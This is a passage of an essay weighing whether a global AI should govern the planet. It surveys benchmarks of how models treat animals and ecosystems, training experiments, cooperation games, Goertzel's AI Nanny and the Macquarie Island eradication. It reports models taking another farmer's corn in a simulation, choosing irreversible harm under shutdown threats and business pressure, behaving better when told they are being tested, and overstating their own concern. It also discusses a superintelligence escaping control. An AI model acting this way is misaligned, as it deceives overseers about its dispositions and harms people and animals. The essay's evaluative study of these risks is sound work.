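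The questions may have produced some of this result, because they described each patient's abilities and little else. The training data probably also included these questionnaires, so the models could have learned which answers sound enlightened.

The team then asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals, and people sorted the continuations. The models complied with 59 per cent of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95 per cent of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

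### Letting a model grade the answers

Because a label or a number can't show whether a model gives good advice, Arturs Kaņepājs and his colleagues built AnimalHarmBench (2025) from Reddit questions and artificial ones. A second language model judges whether the answers risk harm to animals. A later test called MANTA uses everyday requests in which the animals' interests are implicit, followed by three rounds of pushback to test whether the model stops taking those interests into account.

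Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used a model as a judge. Their test, ANIMA, originally had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, town planning and imaginary species. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, passed or failed each answer on up to 13 points. These included whether the answer avoided concern for things that plainly can't feel and whether it mentioned harms that the user had not raised, so a model that refused to discuss animals would do badly.

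Nobody has yet checked whether this judge's grades agree with those of human experts. If the judge has the same habits as the model it grades, it might miss the same animals. Even a perfect judge would grade only the text the model wrote.

### Tickets for a bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The model could choose from seven outings: a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five harmless ones, including a flamenco show. A program checked which ticket the model bought. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options.

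Random choice would have avoided the harmful outings 65 per cent of the time, and none of the tested models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 19 per cent, and the rest between 21 and 40 per cent.

Random choice is a strange standard for a travel agent, however, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the request best. An agent that thought only of the customer would score close to zero. Human travel agents might too, but nobody has tested them on these scenarios. The low scores therefore show that most models usually put what a customer seems to want ahead of an animal's interests, not that they prefer activities that harm animals.

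The results also varied widely between similar outings. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They tended to do better when more of the public discussion of an activity was about animal welfare. Thirteen scenarios are too few to be certain, but the models seem to have learned which outings people criticise rather than a general objection to keeping dolphins in tanks.

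Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the standing instructions described the travel company as one that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 per cent. The instructions didn't list which outings to avoid, so the models could already recognise harm to animals but usually ignored it unless the instructions indicated that the company cared.

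### A pig in front of the tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated cornfield. When an animal stood in the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took about 1 per cent of the tractor's fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything. Rocks damaged the tractor, and the models almost never hit one, so they could clearly use the controls.

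The researchers wrote two sets of instructions. One told the models that they would be scored on crops, teamwork and "your morality", which it did not define. The other left morality out. Neither mentioned any score for sparing animals. A program counted the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal:

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
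| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 per cent with morality mentioned, and its other run was not comparable.

Most of these models can evidently recognise that a moral driver would not crush a pig, but they act on this only when their instructions mention morality. Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature when the instructions mentioned morality and as "just an obstacle" when they did not. The models also needed step-by-step reasoning to spare the animals. When the researchers turned it off in Haiku, the model crushed 94 per cent of the animals even with morality mentioned.

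Even the moral instruction was fragile. It appeared alongside four short points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed these points, Sonnet 5's rate fell to about 3 per cent and Gemini's fell from 39 to about 4 per cent. With the points in place, Gemini tended to reason like a driver following the machine's rules, and any AI that ran real machinery would have pages of such rules.

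All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs, though a boar can presumably suffer as much as a pig. This seems to reverse the earlier result, in which models protected dogs and dolphins but not pigs. One possible explanation for both results is that models protect animals that people own or are fond of, which would exclude an opossum in a cornfield.

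Some models' reasoning described the scenario as a game, and many kind people run over pigs in video games. But the instructions were to act as though the shift were real. A model driving a real tractor might also receive much the same text, and it isn't obvious how it would distinguish a real pig from a simulated one.

### Ecological choices under pressure

It is harder to test how AI systems treat ecosystems than how they treat animals in a field. Northen and Wang made the most direct attempt so far in *Beyond the greenwash* (October 2026). They found that nearly every model gives the green answer to a simple environmental dilemma, so they gave each model 40 operational decisions at six levels of pressure. Northen and Wang used neutral instructions at the lowest level. At higher levels, they made one business figure the only goal, threatened to shut the model down, or told it to ignore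 side effects.

In 22 of the 40 decisions, one option caused irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The researchers measured how often each model chose that option at six levels of pressure, then averaged the six rates, giving the first and last half as much weight as the others. The score runs from 0, if a model never chose irreversible harm, to 1, if it always did. For example, the open model Qwen3-30B chose it in 0, 0, 9, 14, 64 and 77 per cent of cases as the pressure rose, so its score is (0 ÷ 2 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.14 + 0.64 + 0.77 ÷ 2) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.25.

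Twenty-one models that companies offer to the public scored between 0.000 and 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0.000, and the next five scored between 0.114 and 0.232. Of 11 open models tested separately, eight scored between 0.195 and 0.786, and the other three made a usable choice too rarely to get a score.

These scores are rough. Northen and Wang ran each model once, and a change in the software that ran Qwen3-30B moved its score from 0.250 to 0.196. They used Claude models to help write the scenarios, and acknowledge that this may have favoured the Claude models that scored highest. They keep the scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scoring is correct. Some of the harms fall on humans or on the AI itself rather than on nature, so the scores don't measure only how models treat ecosystems.

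### Changing the models by training

If models learned these habits from text, different text might change them. Northen and Wang earlier trained models on examples of technology copied from living things, and found that even a small amount made the models favour biological solutions to problems such as energy and materials. But they now think such training is unlikely to make a model a better steward of the planet, since a model can favour nature's designs without caring what happens to the animals and plants they come from.

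For the new study they gave Qwen3-30B further training on 557 documents, mixed with a larger amount of other text that included some of the earlier biology material. The documents included 198 World Bank evaluations of real projects, rewritten as stories about decisions in which humans, nature and AI could all benefit. They made three versions, with light, medium and heavy training. They also tried a system prompt that told each version to talk about sustainability but let the business figures decide:

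| Version | Irreversible harm at the highest pressure | Score | Score with the "talk green" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.973 |
| Light | 1 of 22 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Medium | 4 of 22 | 0.027 | 0.309 |
| Heavy | 7 of 22 | 0.086 | 0.595 |

All three versions resisted the prompts far better than the original model, and the lightly trained one hardly changed even when the prompt told it to be a hypocrite. Among the three, more training made the model less robust, which surprised the researchers. This might be partly noise, since the gap between the lightly and heavily trained versions is 0.082 and the software change alone had moved a score by 0.054. But the versions ranked in the same order when they answered in free text.

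Every version of the model went ahead in 16 further cases where the researchers thought that was right, so the training had not simply taught it to refuse. Some of these cases involved killing crop pests, however, and a sentientist who worries about insects might not agree that going ahead was so obviously right.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, more compassionate towards animals. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports. Many of the documents claimed that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. A model trained on such documents scored 77 per cent on ANIMA, while one trained on questions with compassionate answers scored 40 per cent. The documents also made the model more compassionate towards humans, although they never mentioned humans.

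Some of the gap may have causes other than compassion. The document model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens (pieces of words), and the other model on 0.19 million. The same Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher scores to its own style. In a separate comparison, documents written by Gemini led to higher scores than documents written by Grok or Claude from the same template.

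The advantage faded with ordinary training in following instructions. The scores were 48 and 42 per cent after 2,500 examples, and 52.2 and 51.7 per cent after 5,000, a difference that could easily be chance. Commercial developers use far more ordinary training, though they could also use far more documents. The kind of later training may also matter. *Helpfulness Hurts* cites experiments in which training on computer code damaged a model's safety training less than general chat or helpfulness data did, because code has little in common with safety data. Northen and Wang have not yet tested whether their own results survive later training.

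### What developers and regulators have written

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. According to Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for Claude refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". This wording is sentientist, since it covers shrimps if they can feel but doesn't cover forests.

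OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" and names no other beneficiaries. The company's Model Spec, a longer document about how its models should behave, treats human safety and human rights as paramount. A model that followed these texts could still treat animals well, but mainly because its users wanted it to.

A sentence about animals doesn't determine what a model will do. In the tractor test, with morality mentioned, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 drove over 0.6 per cent of the animals and its Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 18 per cent. Animal Ethics proposes, as a more practical minimum, that AI systems should avoid causing significant suffering when this requires little sacrifice. A tractor that uses 1 per cent of its fuel to go round a pig meets this standard, but most models failed to meet it when morality wasn't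 mentioned.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes "risk to non-human welfare" among systemic risks, according to Brazilek and colleagues. They hope developers will use their travel test to measure it, but the code doesn't require any particular test. Non-human welfare is also not among the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

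Most other guidelines contain even less. Pérez-Ortiz bases her figure of 16 to 26 per cent on three studies of AI ethics guidelines, by Jobin and colleagues (2019), Rigley and colleagues (2023) and Sebestyén (2025). Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 14 of 84 guidelines, or about 17 per cent, which is probably the source of her lower figure. But Hagendorff and colleagues pointed out that a guideline can include sustainability purely for the sake of future people. The share of guidelines that mention animals for their own sake is therefore probably smaller than either figure.

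### From a test to real power

A model's statement that it cares about nature is weak evidence of how it would use power over nature. Northen and Wang asked the 21 public models in their study to rate their own concern. Only 11 gave a usable rating, and six of those claimed much more concern than they showed under pressure.

A model's behavior in tests is better evidence, but results vary between tests. Of the four models that took both the travel test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the first and worst in the second. In the travel test a model had to notice the harm for itself, whereas in the tractor test it was told of the harm and given a price for it.

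A planetary AI would mostly have to notice harm without being prompted, and the tractor test shows how badly this can go. The models also chose which field to harvest, and the neighbour's corn was often easier to reach. No prompt checked whether they meant to steal, and every model took some of the corn. Mentioning morality saved many animals but made no significant difference to the thefts. Polluting a lake with fertiliser is more like taking the neighbour's corn than like the case of the pig, because nobody stops the farmer at the moment of harm to offer a detour.

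We can also learn more from a bad result than from a good one. A model that crushes pigs to save fuel in a simulation might well do so in a field, but a model that spares them may do so because the scenario looks like a test. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 that it was taking part in an evaluation, its rate fell from 19 to 10 per cent, and when they added that animals counted towards the score, it fell below 1 per cent. In the travel test, a language model searched 3,120 transcripts and found no sign that the agents had noticed they were in a test, but an agent could notice without writing it down. Northen and Wang similarly note that a top score of 0.000 could come from a firm disposition or from a weak one that their scenarios did not test hard enough.

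The travel and tractor tests involved only mammals and birds. A model that steered around every pig and refused to book any bullfight could still drain a marsh without considering the billion insects in it.

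## What speaks for building one?

Most present AI models would be poor guardians of a planet, since they choose to crush a pig to save a little fuel unless somebody mentions morality. But people who want a global AI have in mind one that developers have somehow made reliably friendly. They still need a reason to build it, and they can argue that it would make countries cooperate, represent beings that can't vote, or guard against worse machines. They can also argue that an AI that cares about hens is safer for people.

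### Making countries cooperate

When rain washes fertiliser off one country's fields, the algae may grow along another country's coast. The argument from coordination begins with cases like this:

1. Much ecological damage crosses borders.
2. A country that prevents such damage pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.
3. So each country gains by leaving the work to others, and together they do too little.
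4. A single system could watch every country and act for all of them.
5. So a global AI would protect the planet better than separate countries do.

Economists study the second and third steps with the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a version with seven players. In each round, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player who contributes c tokens ends up with:

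20 − c + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) ÷ 7

Imagine that the players are seven countries around a sea, and the tokens are money for keeping fertiliser out of it. Any one of the countries then faces these results:

| | The other six pay 20 each | The other six pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It pays 20 | 32 | 4.6 |
| It pays nothing | 47.4 | 20 |

Whatever the others do, the country is 15.4 tokens better off if it pays nothing than if it pays all 20, because each token it pays brings back only 1.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens. If all seven countries reason this way, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32.

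None of these countries needs more intelligence to see what is going wrong, and more reasoning can even reduce cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play 15 rounds of a game in which they could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people had in an earlier experiment, while o1-mini, which OpenAI built to reason step by step, contributed 5.4. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated about 60 per cent less often in a one-off game when it reasoned in five or six steps.

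Those models are old by now, and reasoning doesn't always lead to greed. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five AI agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each agent considers whether the others want the same fish, then catches 10 tons. That leaves 50 tons, which double to 100 by the next month. These agents fish the same lake for a year, though, so each has a self-interested reason not to empty it.

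A critic can say that countries lack the will to protect the planet, not the intelligence. In Gardels's *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, the theorist Benjamin Bratton describes our knowledge of climate change as an achievement of planetary-scale computing. If he is right, computing has already revealed the problem, yet humans have still crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. A more intelligent AI might only give governments a more precise account of what they are failing to do.

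But the will to act can depend on knowledge. The astronomer Martin Rees (2019) suggests in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* that governments do little about the future because they aren't confident enough in any one scenario to commit to it. If so, better forecasts would make them more willing to act.

Many countries may also be willing to pay as long as the others do. In the table, a fine of 16 tokens for paying nothing would make paying the better choice in both columns. Players in the experiment could impose such fines. Each could give up one token to take three from an offender, so six players could together take 18 from a free-rider. But each of them would rather leave the punishing to the other five. An AI that detected offenders and fined them automatically would remove the temptation to leave punishment to others, and all seven countries might want one.

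This is a real job for a machine, but an adviser couldn't do it. A manager that any one country could switch off couldn't do it either, because the first country it fined would switch it off. The seven countries would need a manager that only several of them together, perhaps five, could overrule. Such a manager would have much less power than a sovereign. It would also be close to a treaty with good inspectors, and countries that could agree on the machine might be able to agree on the treaty.

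Enforcement can't help if there isn't enough for everyone. In the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), each of five fishers needs seven units of fish per round. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the fishers can safely take 50 units and need only 35. If the capacity falls to 56, they can safely take only 28, so somebody has to go without unless the group has savings from outside the lake. McDougal expects a planetary brain to find "optimal solutions" much faster than human institutions, but the fishers would still disagree about which of them should stop fishing. He also points out that brains use a lot of energy, and asks whether the planet can spare enough for one.

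### Speaking for those without a vote

Fishers can at least argue about their shares. The fish can't, and neither can anything that will live in the lake a century from now. This leads to an argument from representation:

1. Animals and future ecosystems have no vote.
2. People who make decisions tend to neglect those who have no say.
3. Developers could build an AI that took the interests of animals and the state of future ecosystems into account.
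4. So a global AI could correct a bias that elections leave in place.

Baum and the environmental ethicist Andrea Owe have made the best-known case for the third step. They object to slogans such as "AI for people" and "AI for humanity", and prefer "AI for the world" or "AI for the universe" (Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*). They reason about animals much as Singer does, but their moral concern can also include ecosystems, and AI systems that might one day matter morally.

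They mention the universe because, if a superintelligence escaped human control, its designers' decision to include or omit other beings could determine how good or bad nearly everything after that would be.

AI ethics has paid non-human beings little attention. *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe, 2021) reports that 76 of 84 sets of ethical principles and 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence did not consider them. According to Baum and Owe, only 10 of 82 publications on AI and sustainability treated non-human beings as mattering for their own sake. These counts are several years old, and Anthropic, for one, has since included animals in its principles for Claude.

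These arguments are about what an AI should value, not whether anyone should build one with power over the planet. Owe says developers should sometimes leave an AI system unused because of the harm it would do to non-human beings. She also warns that a very well-designed general AI could be catastrophic for some of them if it served humans or other non-human beings. In the full paper, Owe and Baum (2021) take no position on which beings count or how to balance them against humans, so an AI couldn't use their case to decide what to do about wolves and elk. Their case supports building a global AI only if some powerful AI is coming anyway, because the choice would then be whether that AI considers the elk.

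Humans would also have to want to build this representative for animals, and hens need one because humans care so little about them. People who don't care enough to ban cages probably won't build an AI that could overrule their taste for cheap eggs, and if they did care enough to build it, they could simply ban cages instead.

However, people often vote for better treatment of animals than they choose as shoppers. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a law that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, when most American laying hens lived in cages. Much like a country in the payoff table, a shopper who doesn't want to pay extra alone may accept a rule that makes everybody pay. So there might be enough support for a representative of animals even where people's daily habits suggest otherwise.

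The Californians needed only a ballot, but an AI would be more useful for decisions that are too numerous or too technical to vote on, such as which of a hundred shipping routes would kill the fewest whales, or how a dam would affect the animals along a river in 2150. Learning values from behaviour is hard with animals, and Baum and Owe note that it is impossible with future humans, because nobody can observe people who don't yet exist. They suggest using proxies to stand in for those who are absent. A method that worked for whales might also help future humans.

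Future ecosystems are harder to represent than future people or whales. If a government is deciding whether to drain a marsh, the land could remain a marsh or become wheat fields with mice and skylarks. A proxy for "the future ecosystem" would have to know which of the two it represented, but that depends on the government's decision.

### Guarding against worse machines

Goertzel's reason for wanting an AI Nanny has nothing to do with fairness to whales. He thinks somebody has to protect the world from dangerous technology, including unfriendly AI, and that humans can't do it. Goertzel sets out five premises:

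1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people need less money and less intelligence to do great damage.
3. Humans become less and less able to keep watch on technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable.

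He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. He compares it to government, which he also dislikes but thinks we now need. Stone Age people could do without government because there were few of them and their weapons were crude.

The argument extends partly to other species. A superintelligence that used the Earth's matter for its own purposes would destroy whales along with us, and Goertzel mentions the possibility of technology wiping out all life on the planet. But some disasters would strike only people. If terrorists released a virus that infected no other species, many wild animals might be better off. An AI that protected only non-human animals would have no reason to stop such a virus.

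Muehlhauser and Salamon attacked the fourth premise by arguing that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI. The first premise has a different problem. Goertzel thinks a halt is impracticable because if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would seize the opportunity. Yet he concedes that installing a Nanny would require either one party acting without anyone's permission or closer cooperation between the most powerful governments than existed in 2011. Governments that trusted one another enough to put a machine in charge of the world could presumably also agree to restrict AI laboratories. If one country tried to install a Nanny by itself, its rivals would have a strong reason to build their own first.

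Goertzel expects cooperation to become much easier once leaders see how serious the dangers are. But easier cooperation would help a ban as much as a Nanny. He could add that governments would have to agree on the Nanny only once, whereas they would have to keep renewing a ban while the forbidden technology got cheaper. This is a good reply, but agreeing only once would also give governments only one chance to notice a mistake.

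He doesn't claim that a Nanny would be safe. He asks whether it would be better than the alternatives, and invites critics to name a realistic one that is less odious. Suppose the chance that an unfriendly AI takes over is 20 per cent without a Nanny, and 5 per cent with a Nanny that works. Let q be the chance that the Nanny itself goes wrong, and assume that this would be just as bad. If people build it, the chance of disaster is:

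q + (1 − q) × 0.05

This is less than 20 per cent only if q is less than about 16 per cent. If the original danger were 50 per cent, people could accept a Nanny with a q of up to about 47 per cent. Two people who agree about how risky a Nanny is may therefore disagree about building one, because one of them thinks the world without it is more dangerous. Nobody knows any of these probabilities, and the calculation compares the Nanny only with doing nothing.

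### Would an AI that spares hens also spare us?

The argument from generality is for people who care mainly about humans. It asks them to think about how humans treat creatures with less power, and then to imagine being one of those creatures:

1. A superintelligence would have as much power over humans as humans have over other animals, or more.
2. An AI that values weaker beings for their own sake has a reason to treat humans well.
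3. An AI that has learned from human conduct that the strong may use the weak has no such reason.
4. So humans would be safer with an AI that cares about other animals too.

CaML, a group that tries to train compassion into language models, worries about the third step. It fears that AI systems may go from disregarding animals to disregarding any powerless being, which would eventually include us.

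An experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh gives the second step some support. Training a small model on documents about animals also made it more compassionate towards humans. The comparison model was trained on documents about urban density, another politically contested subject, so the gain probably didn't come just from training on arguments for a cause. The difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), and it remained after further training in following instructions (p = 0.009). The experiment only measured what the model wrote and didn't test what it would do with power.

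The experiment doesn't test the third step. To test it, researchers would have to teach models to disregard animals and see whether they became callous towards people. The sinking-boat results suggest they might not. Those models nearly always saved one human rather than 100 dogs, so they seem to have learned that humans are special rather than that the weak don't matter.

In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, the philosopher John Gray Cox (2015) distinguishes an AI that is friendly to humans out of partisanship from one that sincerely aims to promote the good. A good guard dog is partisan in this sense, since it protects its family without caring about anyone else, and the family may be happy with that. If developers could make a superintelligence reliably partisan, humans would probably be safer with it than with one that also had to consider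 other animals.

Whether partisanship would be reliable depends on why the AI took our side. An AI might favour humans because it valued mental ability, as most models seemed to when they gave scarce medicine to the more intelligent chimpanzee. A superintelligence that did so would rank itself, and perhaps other machines, above all of us. The argument from generality is strong against such an AI, because concern for anyone who can suffer doesn't depend on how clever they are, but it is weaker against an AI that favours humans just because they are human.

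### When the numbers are against us

Impartial concern has its own danger because other animals outnumber humans. At Rethink Priorities' median weight for chickens, 0.332, four hens each living a year at their best are worth about 1.33 healthy human years. An AI that simply added up welfare would therefore take a healthy year from a person to give each of the four hens such a year. If it also counted insects, it might take much more from people.

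Cox discusses a case that the philosopher Michael Sandel puts to his Harvard students. A doctor has four patients who each need a different organ, and a fifth who is healthy and unconscious. The doctor could save the four by killing the fifth. Most people are horrified by the idea, but an AI that only counted lives would do it, and it would often sacrifice humans in the same way to save members of other species.

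One of the students proposed taking the organs from one of the four who were going to die anyway. Sandel said that this spoiled his example. Cox thinks we should want an AI to do what the student did and look for further options instead of accepting a dilemma. Negotiators do this professionally, and a superintelligence ought to be better at it. It might grow new organs, or make eggs without hens. But the student's doctor still kills somebody, and some shortages will remain whatever the AI invents, like the one in the lake with room for only 56 units of fish.

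Cox also wants an AI to treat others as they want to be treated, and to look for solutions that everyone can consent to. This would protect humans well, because we can refuse. It would do much less for a hen, who can't take part in a negotiation, so in practice the AI might become partisan again.

A better protection is a limit on how much the AI may harm any individual, whatever others would gain. An AI with this limit would not kill the healthy patient. If the limit covered all sentient beings, the AI would still have a general reason not to sacrifice the weak, which would protect humans as well as the hens. The limit would bring back the difficulties with rights at the marsh, where the insects' rights might rule out ploughing. But the argument from generality needs some such limit, because concern for every individual does not protect humans from a stronger being if the AI may sacrifice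 anyone whenever others would gain more.

Ecocentric concern gives humans even less protection. An AI that valued only the health of ecosystems might support culling a population of 8 billion humans, just as Callicott supported culling deer where there are too many of them.

### Lovelock's shared interest

Lovelock hoped that humans would not have to depend on a machine's values, since intelligent machines would share our interest in a cool planet. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) writes that "initially at least" they will rely on organic life to keep the Earth cool. Living things take carbon dioxide out of the air, and plants cool their surroundings by evaporating water. He gives the example of a conifer that stays cooler on a hot day than a nearby slate roof (NZ Herald).

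In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock puts the limit at an average temperature of 47°C. This limit is for the planet, and computer chips often run hotter. In a hot enough climate, water vapour traps heat, the heat evaporates more of the sea, and the Earth ends up like Venus, where machines would not survive either. The present average is about 15°C, and he thinks it very unlikely that the whole surface will get near 47°C in the imaginable future. He wants to keep the Earth cool mainly because a warm planet would be less likely to recover from an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption.

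Other scientists doubt that machines would need the Earth. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that electronic minds could do without liquid water or an atmosphere, and might prefer the zero gravity of deep space (Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*). Rees had called the biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Machines don't breathe, and oxygen corrodes many of the metals they are made of.

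Lovelock's defenders can answer that the first such machines will be on Earth and depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. That is probably true, and it would give the machines a reason to avoid wrecking the planet for a time. But they might find other ways to cool it. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he expected them to use geoengineering as well as living things, and some forms of it, such as a mirror in orbit, would work without forests.

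Lovelock saw a further difficulty. He told an interviewer that these machines would think at least 10,000 times faster than we do, so they might not worry about the distant day when the Sun overheats the Earth (Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*). A century would seem like a million years to such a machine, so it might not want to wait that long for a forest to grow back if it could build a mirror in a month.

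Even while the shared interest lasted, it might not give us much. Lovelock expected the machines to see us roughly as we see plants, and perhaps to put some of us on display like the plants in Kew Gardens. The machines would need enough living things to cool the planet, but these wouldn't have to include free people or whales. Anyone who wanted to protect free people and whales would have to give the machines another reason to do so before the machines stopped needing a living Earth.

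## What speaks against building one?

A machine could sincerely want people, whales and hens to do well and still harm them by misjudging how one species affects another. Even if it never made a mistake, some philosophers would object to its power over everyone it looked after.

### Cats, rabbits and a missing virus

Ecological plans often misfire because species affect one another in ways that planners overlook. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of jellyfish, which few engineers would think to study when trying to secure a steady supply of electricity. Warming seas change what eats what and allow jellyfish to multiply. The jellyfish then clog the cooling pipes of coastal power stations and force them to shut down.

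Ecologists have traced a longer chain of this kind on Macquarie Island, about halfway between Australia and Antarctica. Seal hunters brought cats there in the early nineteenth century and rabbits, for food, in the 1870s. The rabbits ate the plants that held the steep slopes together. The cats ate about 60,000 seabirds a year, according to an estimate from the 1970s.

In 1978 the authorities released myxoma, a virus that kills rabbits, on Macquarie Island. The plants grew back, but the cats had fewer rabbits to eat and ate more seabirds instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island* (2009). Rangers therefore set out to kill the cats, and killed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers then soared, and the rabbits stripped many of the slopes bare. One landslide killed hundreds of king penguins.

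Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*, gave these estimates of the number of rabbits:

| Period | Cats | Myxoma virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Present | Not yet in wide use | Over 350,000 |
| 1980s and early 1990s | Present | Released almost every year | Under 30,000 |
| 2005 | None | Only old stock left | About 221,000 |

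In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), Dana Bergstrom and her colleagues blamed the surge in rabbits on the removal of the cats. In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues thought that this was at most one of four causes. Supplies of the virus had been unreliable since 1999, the rabbits had twenty years of regrowth to eat, and warmer autumns may have helped their young to survive.

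Dowding and colleagues pointed out that cats were already on the island when rabbits first settled there. They also thought rabbits bred too fast for cats to control. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat up to 13,700 rabbits, but 2,000 females with an average of 19.3 young each would produce almost 40,000 in a season.

Bergstrom's team answered that the earlier cats had plenty of seabirds to eat instead. In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, they repeated their analysis, allowing for how much virus rangers had released each year. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which estimates of rabbit numbers they used. But they had to assume how well the virus worked after the last batch expired in 2002, because nobody had measured it.

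Both teams may be partly right. Cats clearly didn't keep the rabbits down in the 1970s without the virus. But once the virus had made rabbits scarce, the cats may have helped keep them scarce, especially since infected rabbits go blind but keep moving, which probably makes them easy to catch. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, a later study of the island's albatrosses, lists all four causes.

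### What more intelligence would have changed

A more intelligent planner would probably have avoided some of the damage. The people who planned the killing of the cats noted that rabbits might increase, and relied on the virus to prevent this. But the laboratory that made the virus produced its last batch in October 2000, just as the cats disappeared, and governments did not fully fund another solution until 2007. An AI that tracked both the island and the laboratory could have warned the governments years earlier.

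Intelligence alone would not have been enough for the planner to know how many rabbits there were. Until 2005, observers counted them in only eight small areas, none of them on the flat land along the coast. Terauds and colleagues later tried a thermal camera and found more than twice as many rabbits with it as people did with binoculars. In 2009 the Australian Antarctic Division put the 1978 peak at 130,000 rabbits, little more than a third of the later estimate. An AI given only the old counts might have noticed they were unreliable, but it could not have worked out the right number from them.

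It also couldn't have settled what caused the surge. To separate the effect of the cats from that of the virus, ecologists would need data from several years with no cats and a virus that still worked well, but the island never had such years. A superintelligence studying the records today would lack that data too.

A global AI could correct many errors by collecting better data and testing its plans on a few islands before using them elsewhere, but this would be slow, because the effects of a change in a forest may take a century to appear. If the AI were confident enough to use the same plan everywhere at once, it would have no untouched places left for comparison.

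Supporters of a global AI can reply that people already interfere with nature, and know less than the AI would. They can also point out that things turned out fairly well on Macquarie Island. Keith Springer, who managed the next operation there, describes it in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (2016). In 2010 bad weather stopped the helicopters after they had spread poison over about 8 per cent of the island. In 2011 rangers first released a different virus, which killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits, and then poisoned the whole island. Hunters with dogs found only 13 more rabbits. By 2014 the rabbits, rats and mice were gone, at a cost of A$24.7 million.

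The poison also killed scavenging birds. Workers found 2,424 carcasses over the two years, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* reports that both species of giant petrel declined by 30 per cent. Ten years after the operation, the plants were flourishing and the scavenging birds were recovering, though gentoo penguins were declining and nobody knew why (Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*, 2024).

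An ecocentrist would probably call this a success, but a sentientist would first want to know how over 100,000 rabbits died. The case still doesn't support leaving everything alone, since the cats would have gone on killing seabirds, and Bergstrom's team thought removing the cats was necessary. The operation succeeded because people kept watching the island and could change their plans, so ecological ignorance counts most heavily against building a machine whose plans nobody can change.

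### Why a kind master is still a master

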